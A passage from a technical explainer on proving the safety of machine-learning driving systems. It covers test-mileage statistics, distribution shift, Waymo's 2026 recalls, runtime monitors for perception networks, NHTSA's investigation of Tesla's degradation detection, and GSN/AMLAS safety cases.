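with mean (N − k)/(N + 1). For k = 0 this reproduces the formula above. With one miss in 2,995 encounters, the confidence that λ is below 1 in 1,000 falls from 95% to 80%. In their simulation of a car overtaking on a highway, one version of the system crashed or left the road in two of 50 runs, which puts the upper limit on its failure probability at 12%. Their proof sets the error level after counting the failures, although the conformal theorem it relies on requires a level fixed in advance. The limits are correct all the same, because they coincide with the standard exact limits for a binomial count.

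The theorem requires starting states drawn independently from the distribution the system will meet in use. In the simulation, Tabbara and colleagues drew positions and speeds uniformly from ranges they had chosen, so the 12% still depends on an assumed distribution. Only testing in real use avoids this assumption, and only while that use stays the same.

### How far a driverless car would have to drive

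The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013.

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
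|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below that of human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

All the figures assume 95% confidence, and those in the last row also assume an 80% chance that the test detects the improvement. The first row uses the failure-free formula. The figures in the other rows are much larger because they allow for failures, and a precise estimate needs many failures. For example, estimating the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths.

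Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. They concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release. Fleets have since grown. At that pace, about 3,900 cars, the number in Waymo's freeway recall of June 2026, would cover 275 million miles in four months but would still need 13 years to cover 11 billion.

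The human benchmark also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars became safer. A driverless car that matched human drivers at the start of its test could be less safe than they are by the end.

### Adding what the makers already believe

RAND's calculation leaves out everything engineers know about a car before it reaches the road. A Bayesian analysis can include this knowledge in a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and then update the prior with the test results. But few engineers could justify a complete prior, and when a test produces no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior's shape.

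Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, let the assessor state a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the car's death rate is at most ε. Many priors fit that belief, and the method finds the one that leads to the weakest conclusion. If nobody dies in the test, this worst prior puts 90% of the probability exactly at ε and the other 10% just above the rate p that the assessor hopes to rule out. A car only slightly too dangerous is the hardest kind to tell from a safe one. For small rates, n miles without a death then change the odds in the car's favour to

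odds after = odds before × e^((p − ε)·n)

Zhao and colleagues set p at the human death rate and ε at a hundredth of it. To reach 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, an assessor who starts at 90%, or 9 to 1, has to roughly double the odds, which takes 69 million miles instead of RAND's 275 million. An assessor who starts at 10%, or 1 to 9, has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

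The method is much stricter once people have died. To support a fatality rate 20% below the human one after 43 deaths, it requires 79 billion miles, compared with 5 to 6.4 billion for the other methods Zhao and colleagues examined. No number of miles will support a rate below ε, because the assessor has expressed no belief about rates that low.

Suppose the braking car's makers are 90% confident, from their tests, that λ is at most 0.0005. They then need 1,494 encounters without a miss, half the earlier number, to be 95% confident that λ is at most 0.001. Only one or two of those encounters would be expected to be in fog, and there is a 22% chance that none would be. The 90% confidence also depends on the estimate of λ, which assumes that fog makes up 0.1% of encounters. If that assumption is wrong, the prior is wrong too, and the shorter test is even less likely than the longer one to reveal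 the error.

### Moving to another city or season

RAND's calculation and the conservative method both treat each mile as an independent trial with the same chance of failure. Zhao and colleagues concede that this may not hold, because manufacturers update their cars during testing and send them to new places. They suggest that simple safety mechanisms around the learned software might keep the overall failure rate roughly constant. This is a reason to use the model as a first approximation, but it is not evidence of the failure rate in a city where the cars have never driven.

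They therefore extend the method to a car that moves from city A to city B. The assessor states a confidence φ that the car's death rate is no higher in B than in A. Suppose the car has driven 69 million miles in A without a death, which is just enough to support the claim there.

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles needed in B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
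| 80% | about 170 million |

A doubt of one in a hundred already requires 19 million miles. At 80%, the car needs more miles in B than the 69 million it needed in A, despite its good record in A. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor had a strong belief about the car's death rate in A, but for B has only the weaker belief that the rate compares well with A's. A long enough spotless record in A can even weaken the case for B, because it suggests a death rate in A so low that B is unlikely to match it.

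Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, also allow a direct belief about the new environment. In their example, a hypothetical car has driven through autumn and winter, when 14% of situations are difficult, and now faces spring and summer, when 9% are. They assume 80% confidence that it fails in at most 1 in 10,000 situations in either half of the year, and 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter. After 200 summer situations without a failure, they calculate 84.4% confidence that the summer failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free situations from the previous winter raises this to 89.9%.

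Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues present these percentages as the lowest that the stated beliefs allow, but lower ones are possible. One prior that meets every stated condition includes a 10% chance that the car never fails in winter but slightly exceeds the limit in summer. It gives 82.7% without the winter record and 84.7% with it. They value the 1,000 winter situations at about 120 summer ones, while this prior makes them worth about 160. Either way, the winter evidence keeps less than a fifth of its value, even though the assessor is fairly sure that conditions have improved.

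If conditions get worse, the confidence gained from earlier operation may be lost entirely. In the city model, when φ is no greater than the initial doubt about the car (10% in the example), the guaranteed confidence for B is zero however far the car has driven in A. The makers of the braking car know that the coast has more fog than the places in their record, so they cannot claim that conditions there are no worse. They could still apply the ratio bound for shifted distributions, but with r = 20 a proven rate of 1 in 1,000 weakens to a limit of 1 in 50.

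### Waymo's 271 million miles

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, with trained operators on board. The project became Waymo, which reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. This is the largest sample from real use among the driverless services in these examples, so it is a good test of what operating experience can show.

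Waymo's cars were involved in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for comparable human drivers. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% less frequent. Waymo has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone, as expected from RAND's figures, so it does not report them separately.

| Area | Miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers' | Reduction |
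|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's crash counts come from the reports that operators of driverless cars must file with NHTSA, the American road-safety agency. They include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The human crash rates come from police records and traffic volumes in the same counties, and cover only passenger vehicles. Waymo weights these rates towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates differ between neighbourhoods. The method follows *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues.

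Police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes, according to a national estimate, so Waymo raises the human rate to compensate. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74%. The reduction in crashes where an airbag inflated is also 82%, and that figure doesn't need the correction. It also answers the objection that Waymo's cars have fewer people in them to injure, since they have no driver and sometimes no passengers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for the robotaxis and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

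The evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes on these streets is therefore strong. But the 82% reduction depends on the mix of cities. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, which together account for 59% of the miles, the reduction is about 68%. San Francisco raises the average because human drivers there crash so often. The data include little or no driving in snow, and the comparison does not adjust for time of day and pools many versions of the software. It also covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison.

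Waymo says the figures do not establish whether its cars are safe enough. It bases that judgment on its safety case, which it completes before release, and treats the mileage as a later check.

### The flooded road

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to floodwater too deep to cross on a road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. According to the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might be unable to cross, slowed down and drove on. Four days later, Waymo's safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles.

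The car recognised the floodwater but failed in what it did next. This encounter would count as a success in a test of whether the network recognises floodwater, and a robustness proof for the image could have been valid.

One such event hardly affects an average over 271 million miles. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one mile in 100,000 runs through a dangerous flood and that one injury crash occurs per 100 of those miles. That rate is more than 2,600 times the human drivers' average. Over Waymo's whole distance, it would add 27 crashes to about 182, and the reduction would fall from 82% to 80%. Anyone looking only at the total could easily mistake the change for random variation.

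On the day of the event, Waymo applied an interim remedy that narrowed the approved scope of operation, in effect the ODD. It used weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to exclude more of the times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. The remedy did not change how the cars respond to water. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report on May 6.

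Narrowing the scope makes Q safer without improving the car. It can work immediately, which a software update rarely does, but it depends on forecasts and maps that identify the risky roads in time. It also stops the evidence from growing, because cars that avoid floods can drive another 100 million miles without showing whether they would now stop at one.

### The closed freeway lanes

The other large problem of 2026 arose on freeways, which the 82% comparison does not cover. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the incidents. In Phoenix, one car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under active construction. Waymo says the cars failed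 to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

The events in these 13 entries happened on three days. Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place, so the events were not the independent trials that the sample-size formulas assume. A fleet can drive millions of miles without an incident and then have seven in a day because somebody put out cones in an unfamiliar pattern.

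Waymo stopped freeway driving again on May 19 and on June 8 decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on June 25, and by June 29 every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the update.

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). A widely shared video showed a Waymo trying to pass police who were holding back traffic (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended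 freeway driving nationwide. It had offered this service in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) gives Waymo's account of two more recalls, filed on November 19. One covers "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving. Waymo says these events caused no collisions or injuries. The other followed a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something briefly hid the officer from view.

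Waymo completed the update for manual traffic control on November 6. As of November 23, it was still working on the remedy for closed lanes. The California restriction will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

Waymo's low crash rate is consistent with the state's finding of an imminent hazard. Waymo's figures count injuries on surface streets. The closed-lane events happened on freeways and injured nobody, so they would not have changed those figures however often they occurred. The regulator was judging what could happen to road workers if a car entered their lane at speed.

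Mileage will not show whether the next remedy works, either. To show with 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than 1 in 1,000 closed lanes, Waymo would need 2,995 independent encounters with closures without entering one, and the recall reports do not state how many closures its cars have met. Each remedy needs its own evidence, as a problem with school buses shows. Late in 2025, Waymo updated its software to stop its cars from passing school buses while their red lights were flashing. In November 2026, NHTSA began to investigate whether that update had failed, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

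## Can a running system detect that its assumptions no longer hold?

Records of ordinary use may not show that conditions have changed until after many encounters, and sometimes not until after an accident. But a car that drives into fog has to react before it reaches the next pedestrian. Its makers can add a runtime monitor, a component that checks during operation whether an assumption still holds. They also need a fallback, a safe action that follows an alarm, such as slowing down, stopping or handing control to a person.

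Monitors check something measurable that tends to accompany errors, because they cannot check directly whether the network has just missed somebody. A direct check would require the correct answer, and a car with another reliable source for that answer would not need the network. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish monitors of the operating conditions, of the input data, and of the model's internal values and outputs. They built one of each for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

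### Operating conditions and sensor health

The simplest monitor compares measurements with the ODD table. If the permitted range of attribute aⱼ runs from lⱼ to uⱼ, the monitor raises an alarm when

aⱼ < lⱼ or aⱼ > uⱼ for any j,

or when the measurements break a conditional rule. In the braking car, it would raise an alarm if visibility fell below 100 m while the car was travelling faster than 30 km/h. Checks of sensor health have the same form. For example, the time since the last image must stay below a limit, and so must the share of the lens that dirt covers. Dario and colleagues point out that engineers can verify and certify monitors that consist of such rules, which is much harder for a neural network.

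In the runway system, this monitor uses the aircraft's position and orientation, which could come from GPS and motion sensors. It checks six ranges, including a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles along the approach and a roll angle of at most 10° to either side. Of the 12,212 training images, 7,868 (64%) lay inside all six ranges, and Dario and colleagues removed the others before training. The ODD also requires clear daylight without fog or rain, but the dataset contains no weather records, so the monitor doesn't check the weather and would raise no alarm in fog.

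Such a monitor also misses inliers, which are wrong values within the permitted range. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) mentions a software module that calculates temperatures in Celsius for a system that expects Fahrenheit. The system would read a warm day of 25 °C as 25 °F, or about −4 °C, which is within any sensible range.

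If nobody can write down the ranges in advance, engineers can derive them from recorded data, which is the subject of *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026). Several established methods fit a boundary around a sample of data points. However, a boundary around the braking car's log would exclude any safe condition missing from the log, and the monitor would raise a false alarm in that condition.

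### Unusual single inputs

A monitor can compare each image with the training data to catch conditions that nobody listed. Dario and colleagues measure four properties of an image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the number of edges. They fit a distribution to each property in the training images, and the monitor raises an alarm if a new image has an extreme value for any property. If the accepted range for each property excludes 1% of ordinary images, the monitor raises false alarms on 1% to 4% of them, depending on how much the excluded images overlap.

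Separate ranges miss unusual combinations of ordinary values. The Mahalanobis distance, which appears in many of the methods that Hodge and colleagues review, takes combinations into account:

D(z) = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) )

Here z is a list of an image's features, such as the values in a late layer of the network; μ is the average list for the training images; and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. The makers of the braking car would calculate μ and Σ once, choose a threshold that D exceeds for 1% of a separate set of ordinary images, and compute D for every new image.

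Suppose there are only two features, brightness and contrast, with a correlation of 0.8, so that bright images usually have high contrast. An image one standard deviation above average in both has a distance of 1.05. An image one standard deviation above average in brightness and one below in contrast has a distance of 3.16, although neither value is unusual on its own. If the features follow a normal distribution, only 0.7% of ordinary images are at least that far from the average.

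Other monitors record which neurons, the small units that make up a network, are active. *nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) describes an early version. The tool runs the network on the training images and records which neurons in a chosen layer are on for each image. It stores these patterns in a decision diagram, a compact structure that can be searched quickly. During operation, it issues a warning if a new image's pattern is not in the diagram. A layer of 40 neurons has about 1.1 trillion possible patterns, and 100,000 training images can produce at most one in 11 million of them. Many harmless images may therefore cause warnings unless the monitor also accepts patterns that differ from a stored one in a few neurons.

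Dario and colleagues use a related method for their third monitor. They collect the values in the network's last layer for each runway it detected correctly in training, sort them into groups and enclose each group in a box. The monitor raises an alarm when a new detection's values lie outside every box. This can reveal a wrong detection, but it is poorly suited to the braking car, because when the network misses a pedestrian, the monitor has no detection to check.

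### Changes in a stream of inputs

One foggy image does not show that the mix of conditions has changed, because fog was possible under P too. To detect a change in frequencies, a monitor has to examine many images together. A two-sample test compares a batch of recent images with a batch from the original data. Hodge and colleagues describe a commercial tool from Striveworks that compresses images to a few numbers and applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, among others. For one such number, let F and G be its cumulative distribution functions among n recent and m original images. The test reports a change at the 5% level if

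max |F(x) − G(x)| > 1.36 · √( (n + m) / (n · m) )

With 1,000 images in each batch, the threshold is 0.061. An increase in fog from 0.1% to 2% of encounters shifts the distribution of a visibility measure by only about 0.019, so the makers would need about 10,000 images in each batch for the shift to reach the threshold. When they can specify the change they are looking for, they would do better to count the images that show it. Among 1,000 images, they would expect one in fog before the increase and 20 after it.

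Repeated tests cause a further problem. If a car runs the test every day on fresh images, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and after two weeks the chance of at least one is 51%. Conformal martingales avoid this. A martingale is a model of a fair game, in which a player's expected capital never changes. The monitor in effect bets against the assumption that new images are exchangeable with old ones, and a large profit is evidence that the assumption is false. The procedure has four steps:

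1. Give each new image a score, such as the density of fog, and calculate p, the share of images so far, including the new one, with a score at least as high. A random rule breaks ties.
2. If the images are exchangeable, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Choose a betting function b(p) whose average over these values is 1.
3. Start with a capital of 1 and multiply it by b(p) after each image.
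4. Raise an alarm when the capital reaches 100.

If the images are exchangeable, the monitor has at most a 1% chance of ever raising an alarm, however long it runs (Ville's inequality).

For the braking car, suppose the makers begin with scores from 10,000 old images, about ten of them in fog. They could set b(p) to 10 if p is at most 0.002 and to 0.982 otherwise, which averages 1. Under the old mix, the capital slowly shrinks between rare wins. Under the coastal mix, foggy images arrive 20 times as often. If three of the first 120 images are foggy, the capital reaches 10³ × 0.982¹¹⁷, or about 119, which triggers the alarm. On average, the alarm takes between 150 and 230 images. But the betting function has to suit the change. The smoother function 1/(2√p), which also averages 1, would lose capital on the coast, because its losses on the 98% of images without fog outweigh its gains on the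 rest.

Successive camera frames are not exchangeable, and three frames of one fog bank would trigger an alarm, so the makers have to leave enough time between images. This delay makes the method too slow to protect the car from the first fog bank, but the makers could use the method to detect that they need to recalculate λ.

### Verified regions as guards

A verifier can prove that a network gives the same answer throughout a region around an input, so a monitor can check whether new inputs lie in such a region. Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, describe the steps. A clustering algorithm divides the training data into groups of similar points with the same label. The verifier then looks for the largest radius rⱼ around the centre cⱼ of each group within which the network's answer cannot change. The system stores the centres and radii, and accepts an input x during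 operation if

‖x − cⱼ‖ ≤ rⱼ for some j.

Grese and Pasareanu suggest using these "safe regions" as guards, or as a measure of confidence for a safety controller. They expect each region to be larger than a ball around a single input because it starts from a group of points. An accepted input comes with a proof that the network gives a particular answer, which no other monitor here provides. The correctness of that answer still depends on the assumption that the true label is constant within the region.

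The method suits networks with few inputs, such as the five numbers that ACAS Xu receives. It would reject nearly every camera image. Suppose the camera adds noise with a standard deviation of two brightness steps to each of the 150,528 numbers in an image. Two photographs of the same motionless street will differ by more than eight steps in several hundred of those numbers, so even a region with a radius of 8/255 around the first photograph would exclude the second.

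### A fog monitor for the braking car

Suppose the makers add a monitor that raises an alarm in 95% of encounters in fog and in 1% of all other encounters. They also assume that every alarm triggers a fallback that prevents the harm a miss would cause. The table shows what happens in 100,000 encounters.

| | Assumed mix, 0.1% fog | Coastal mix, 2% fog |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms in fog | 95 | 1,900 |
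| False alarms | 999 | 980 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 9% | 66% |
| Misses by the network | 32.9 | 127.8 |
| Misses that the fallback makes harmless | 5.0 | 95.3 |
| Harmful misses that remain | 27.9 | 32.5 |

Under the assumed mix, only 9% of alarms are right, because fog is so rare that false alarms outnumber real ones. On the coast, two thirds of the same monitor's alarms are right. A driver's trust in the alarm would therefore depend on where they live.

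The monitor lowers the failure probability on the coast from 0.001278 to about 0.00033, the figure the makers calculated before they knew about the coastal fog. This is still more than three times their target of 0.00009, since most of the remaining misses happen at night.

Dario and colleagues evaluate monitors with three similar quantities: the share of dangerous images that the monitor rejects (safety gain), the share of dangerous images that it accepts (residual hazard), and the share of safe images that it rejects (availability cost). On the coast, for each miss prevented, the braking car has about 29 alarms in encounters where the network would have seen the pedestrian anyway. Under the assumed mix, it has more than 200.

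The 95% detection rate comes from a test, so it also depends on an assumed distribution of inputs. If the makers tested the monitor on 100 foggy images and it detected 95, the true rate for that kind of fog could plausibly be between 89% and 98%. Coastal fog may differ, and if the monitor detects only 60% of it, the failure probability is 0.00068, twice the calculated value.

The calculation also assumes that, in fog, the monitor is as likely to detect the fog when the network misses a pedestrian as when it does not. In the worst case, the monitor fails in exactly those 5% of foggy encounters in which the network also fails. The failure probability is then 0.00128, so the monitor provides almost no benefit, although it still detects 95% of fog. This could happen if both use the same camera and a patch of mist hides only the pedestrian. To find out, the makers have to count the alarms among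 the foggy test images in which the network missed a pedestrian.

### Unusual inputs and unsafe systems

Under the assumed mix, 27.9 of the braking car's 32.9 misses in 100,000 encounters happen by day or on ordinary nights, so a perfect detector of unfamiliar conditions would give no alarm for them. It would give an alarm in every foggy encounter, although the network detects 95% of the pedestrians in fog.

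Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers for treating "in distribution" as safe and "out of distribution" as unsafe. A system may handle an unfamiliar input well, and a shift can even be harmless or useful, as when a medical dataset contains more patients from a minority group than before. A detector's accuracy in separating familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones therefore does not measure the system's safety, though some researchers use it that way. Hodge and colleagues still consider an alarm for an unfamiliar input justified, because the safety case does not cover how the system performs on such inputs.

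For this reason, Dario and colleagues argue that monitors of a network's internal values should be judged by whether they predict the network's errors, not by whether they recognise unfamiliar data. Many methods published as detectors of unfamiliar data are monitors of this kind. Predicting the network's errors is closer to what a safety claim needs, but it still concerns only the component. Neither kind of monitor can detect whether the car is parked or whether its brakes could still stop it in time.

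### What a detector cannot learn

Some errors are unavoidable however good the detector is. Suppose it raises an alarm for a share α of images from P and stays silent for a share β of images from Q. The images on which it stays silent form a set with probability 1 − α under P and β under Q. The two probabilities of one set can differ by at most the total variation distance, so

α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q)

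The distance between the assumed mix and the coastal mix is 0.02, so the two error rates of any detector that sees a single photograph add up to at least 98%. Such a detector cannot reliably tell which mix the car is driving in. A detector can only recognise fog in one photograph, or collect many images and test them together.

A detector can fail even where P and Q do not overlap, because its makers train it on a finite sample of P and usually have no sample of Q. Suppose 90% of the images from a town are ordinary and each of the rest shows one of 10,000 equally likely rare sights, such as a painted wall or a carnival costume. A training set of 10,000 images will contain fewer than 1,000 of these sights, so about 9% of new images will show something that is normal for the town but missing from the training set.

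Now suppose there is a second town where the missing sights never occur, but they are what the car will meet when it moves elsewhere. The same training set could have come from either town, so a detector trained on it has to treat those sights the same way in both. If it raises an alarm for them, its false-alarm rate in the first town is 9%. If it doesn't, it misses every unfamiliar image after the car leaves the second town. More computing power doesn't help, because the training set doesn't contain the information needed to tell the towns apart.

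Detection requires further assumptions, such as that dangerous images lie far from ordinary ones in feature space. Hodge and colleagues describe how this assumption can fail. An unfamiliar object may have the same texture or shape as a familiar one, so the two may have almost the same features even though their meanings are quite different.

The makers can also specify what the detector should look for. Hodge and colleagues cite work by Fort and others with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. Given only the names of the unfamiliar classes, CLIP recognised images from them with over 90% accuracy, even though these classes resembled the familiar ones. But somebody had to supply the names. The error rate would also be far too high for rare conditions. If a fog monitor had 90% detection and 10% false alarms, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct under the assumed mix.

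### Time to react

An alarm is useful only if the car can still avoid the harm. Let v be the car's speed and a its deceleration when braking. If the monitor needs a time t₁ to recognise the condition, the software t₂ to pass on the alarm, and the brakes or the driver t₃ to respond, the car stops within a distance of

v · (t₁ + t₂ + t₃) + v² / (2a)

Suppose the car enters a fog bank and the network misses a pedestrian 50 m ahead. The monitor takes 0.5 seconds, the software takes 0.1 seconds, and the brakes can decelerate the car at 7 m/s².

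| Fallback | Response time | Stopping distance at 60 km/h | Stopping distance at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic braking | 0.3 s | 35 m | 12 m |
| Handover to the driver | 2.5 s | 72 m | 31 m |

At 60 km/h, the car would reach the pedestrian before a driver who takes over had begun to brake, but at 30 km/h, with the same monitor and driver, it would stop in time. It therefore helps to slow down before the fog is thick enough to cause many misses. According to *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026), monitors of the operating domain can detect an approaching limit and reduce the car's functions before its performance becomes unsafe.

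It is hard to make a monitor raise alarms quickly without also raising many false ones. A monitor that checks five times a second with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time would produce 180 false alarms an hour. The makers can require ten alarms in a row, but this adds almost two seconds, and the automatically braking car would then need more than 60 m to stop from 60 km/h. This requirement also removes fewer false alarms than it would if they were independent, since a reflection that triggers one may keep triggering them for several seconds.

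The fallback also has to be safe in the conditions that triggered it. A car that stops in its lane in thick fog may be hit from behind. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* cites a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues in which both the timing of an emergency manoeuvre and the way the car stopped affected safety. Zheng and colleagues recommend a Simplex architecture, in which a learned controller normally drives the machine and a simpler, formally verified controller takes over when a monitor detects a violated constraint.

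Hodge and colleagues describe FORTRESS, which uses a general-purpose model to plan a fallback for a robot in real time and accepts the plan if it does not come close to a known failure. This could help where no single action is always safe, but it offers little protection against kinds of failure that nobody has recorded. Even a correct detection doesn't help if the car drives on, as Waymo's did at the flooded road.

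### The investigation of Tesla's degradation detection

The largest public case about a monitor of this kind is still open. Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. In mid-2021, Tesla began removing radar from its cars and relying on cameras alone. It also introduced a degradation detection system, which has to recognise when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and warn the driver.

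NHTSA began to examine this system in October 2024, after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, by the end of this first stage on March 18, 2026. In the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, warned the driver only immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. If that account is right, the monitor and the network failed together, as in the worst case for the fog monitor.

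Tesla began to develop an update on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By the company's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. The three-in-nine figure can't be used to estimate how often the updated system detects dangerous conditions, because NHTSA's list includes only crashes, not occasions when a warning worked. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

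On the same day in March, NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. The agency is also examining six more incidents. It has reported concerns about both the original and the updated system but has not concluded that the cars have a defect. When it opened the analysis, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

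NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2, 2026) asks Tesla for much of what an outsider would need to evaluate a monitor. Tesla has to describe the conditions that the system recognises and those it "cannot recognize". For each condition that leads to a handover, it has to give the time from the first appearance of the obstruction to its detection, from detection to the alert, and from the alert to the system switching off. NHTSA also wants the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and missed conditions, and the number of examples of fog, glare and dust in the training and test data. It also asks whether changes meant to reduce false braking made the system miss more real problems.

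In answer to the question about unrecognised conditions, Tesla can list only those it knows about. The list could still be useful, because drivers would learn when to expect no warning. In 2024, Tesla also changed the alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked for the reasons and for any tests of how these changes affected drivers.

Tesla generally holds that the driver is responsible. CKOM, reporting on a separate investigation of FSD, writes that Tesla has argued to regulators and courts that it repeatedly told drivers the cars cannot drive themselves and that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) also says that the system requires active supervision and "does not make the vehicle autonomous". An attentive driver can see fog without an alert, so a late warning need not lead to a crash. But NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine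 crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded the system's abilities. The agency has also asked Tesla whether several public statements are accurate, including one that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions".

Transport Topics reported that the agency's upgrade of the case could provide the basis for a recall, and that Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment from Bloomberg News. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated August 6, gave Tesla until September 23 to answer eight of the 24 requests. The question about unrecognised conditions was not among them, so its deadline remained August 12. By early December 2026, there was no sign of a recall or a decision to close the case.

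## How are the assumptions recorded and kept current, and what do regulators ask for?

In July 2026, NHTSA had to ask Tesla which conditions its degradation detection system cannot recognise. Makers who keep a thorough safety case list such conditions before they sell the car and link each one to the claims that depend on it. They also have to update the list whenever the network, the car or the operating environment changes.

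### Context, assumption or side-claim

Many engineers draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard set of symbols. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the main ones. A goal is a claim, a strategy is the reasoning that splits it into narrower goals, and a solution is the evidence for a goal that isn't split further. The braking car's makers could record their beliefs about fog in three ways.

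| Form | Example | Support within the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Context | "Encounters happen in the conditions listed in version 3 of the ODD" | None, because it only defines what the claim is about |
| Assumption | "Fog makes up 0.1% of encounters" | None, because the makers take it as true |
| Side-claim | "Fog is rare enough for the car to meet its target" | Its own evidence, such as a log of encounters |

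GSN also has a mark called an assurance claim point. Engineers place it on the line between two parts of the diagram, and it links to a separate argument for trusting that connection.

If a claim depends on a statement about the environment that could become false in use, the makers should turn that statement into a side-claim. Otherwise nobody has to look for evidence that it is true. Assumptions recorded as context are the easiest to overlook. Paterson and colleagues record the description of the operating environment as context. They accept that it may need its own argument but leave that argument out of their diagrams for clarity, so an engineer who copies the diagrams could easily leave it out too.

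### AMLAS stage by stage

The diagrams are part of AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that covers a trained network. Its six stages run alongside development, and engineers return to earlier stages when a later one reveals a problem. Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a stop-sign detector for British roads.

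| Stage | What engineers do | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Give the component its share of the system's safety requirements | Correct detection in 95% of frames within 80 m of a sign, false detections in under 1% of frames, position correct to within 1.2 m |
| 2. Requirements | Turn these into measures of performance and robustness | Mean average precision of at least 0.90, in all listed levels of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage |
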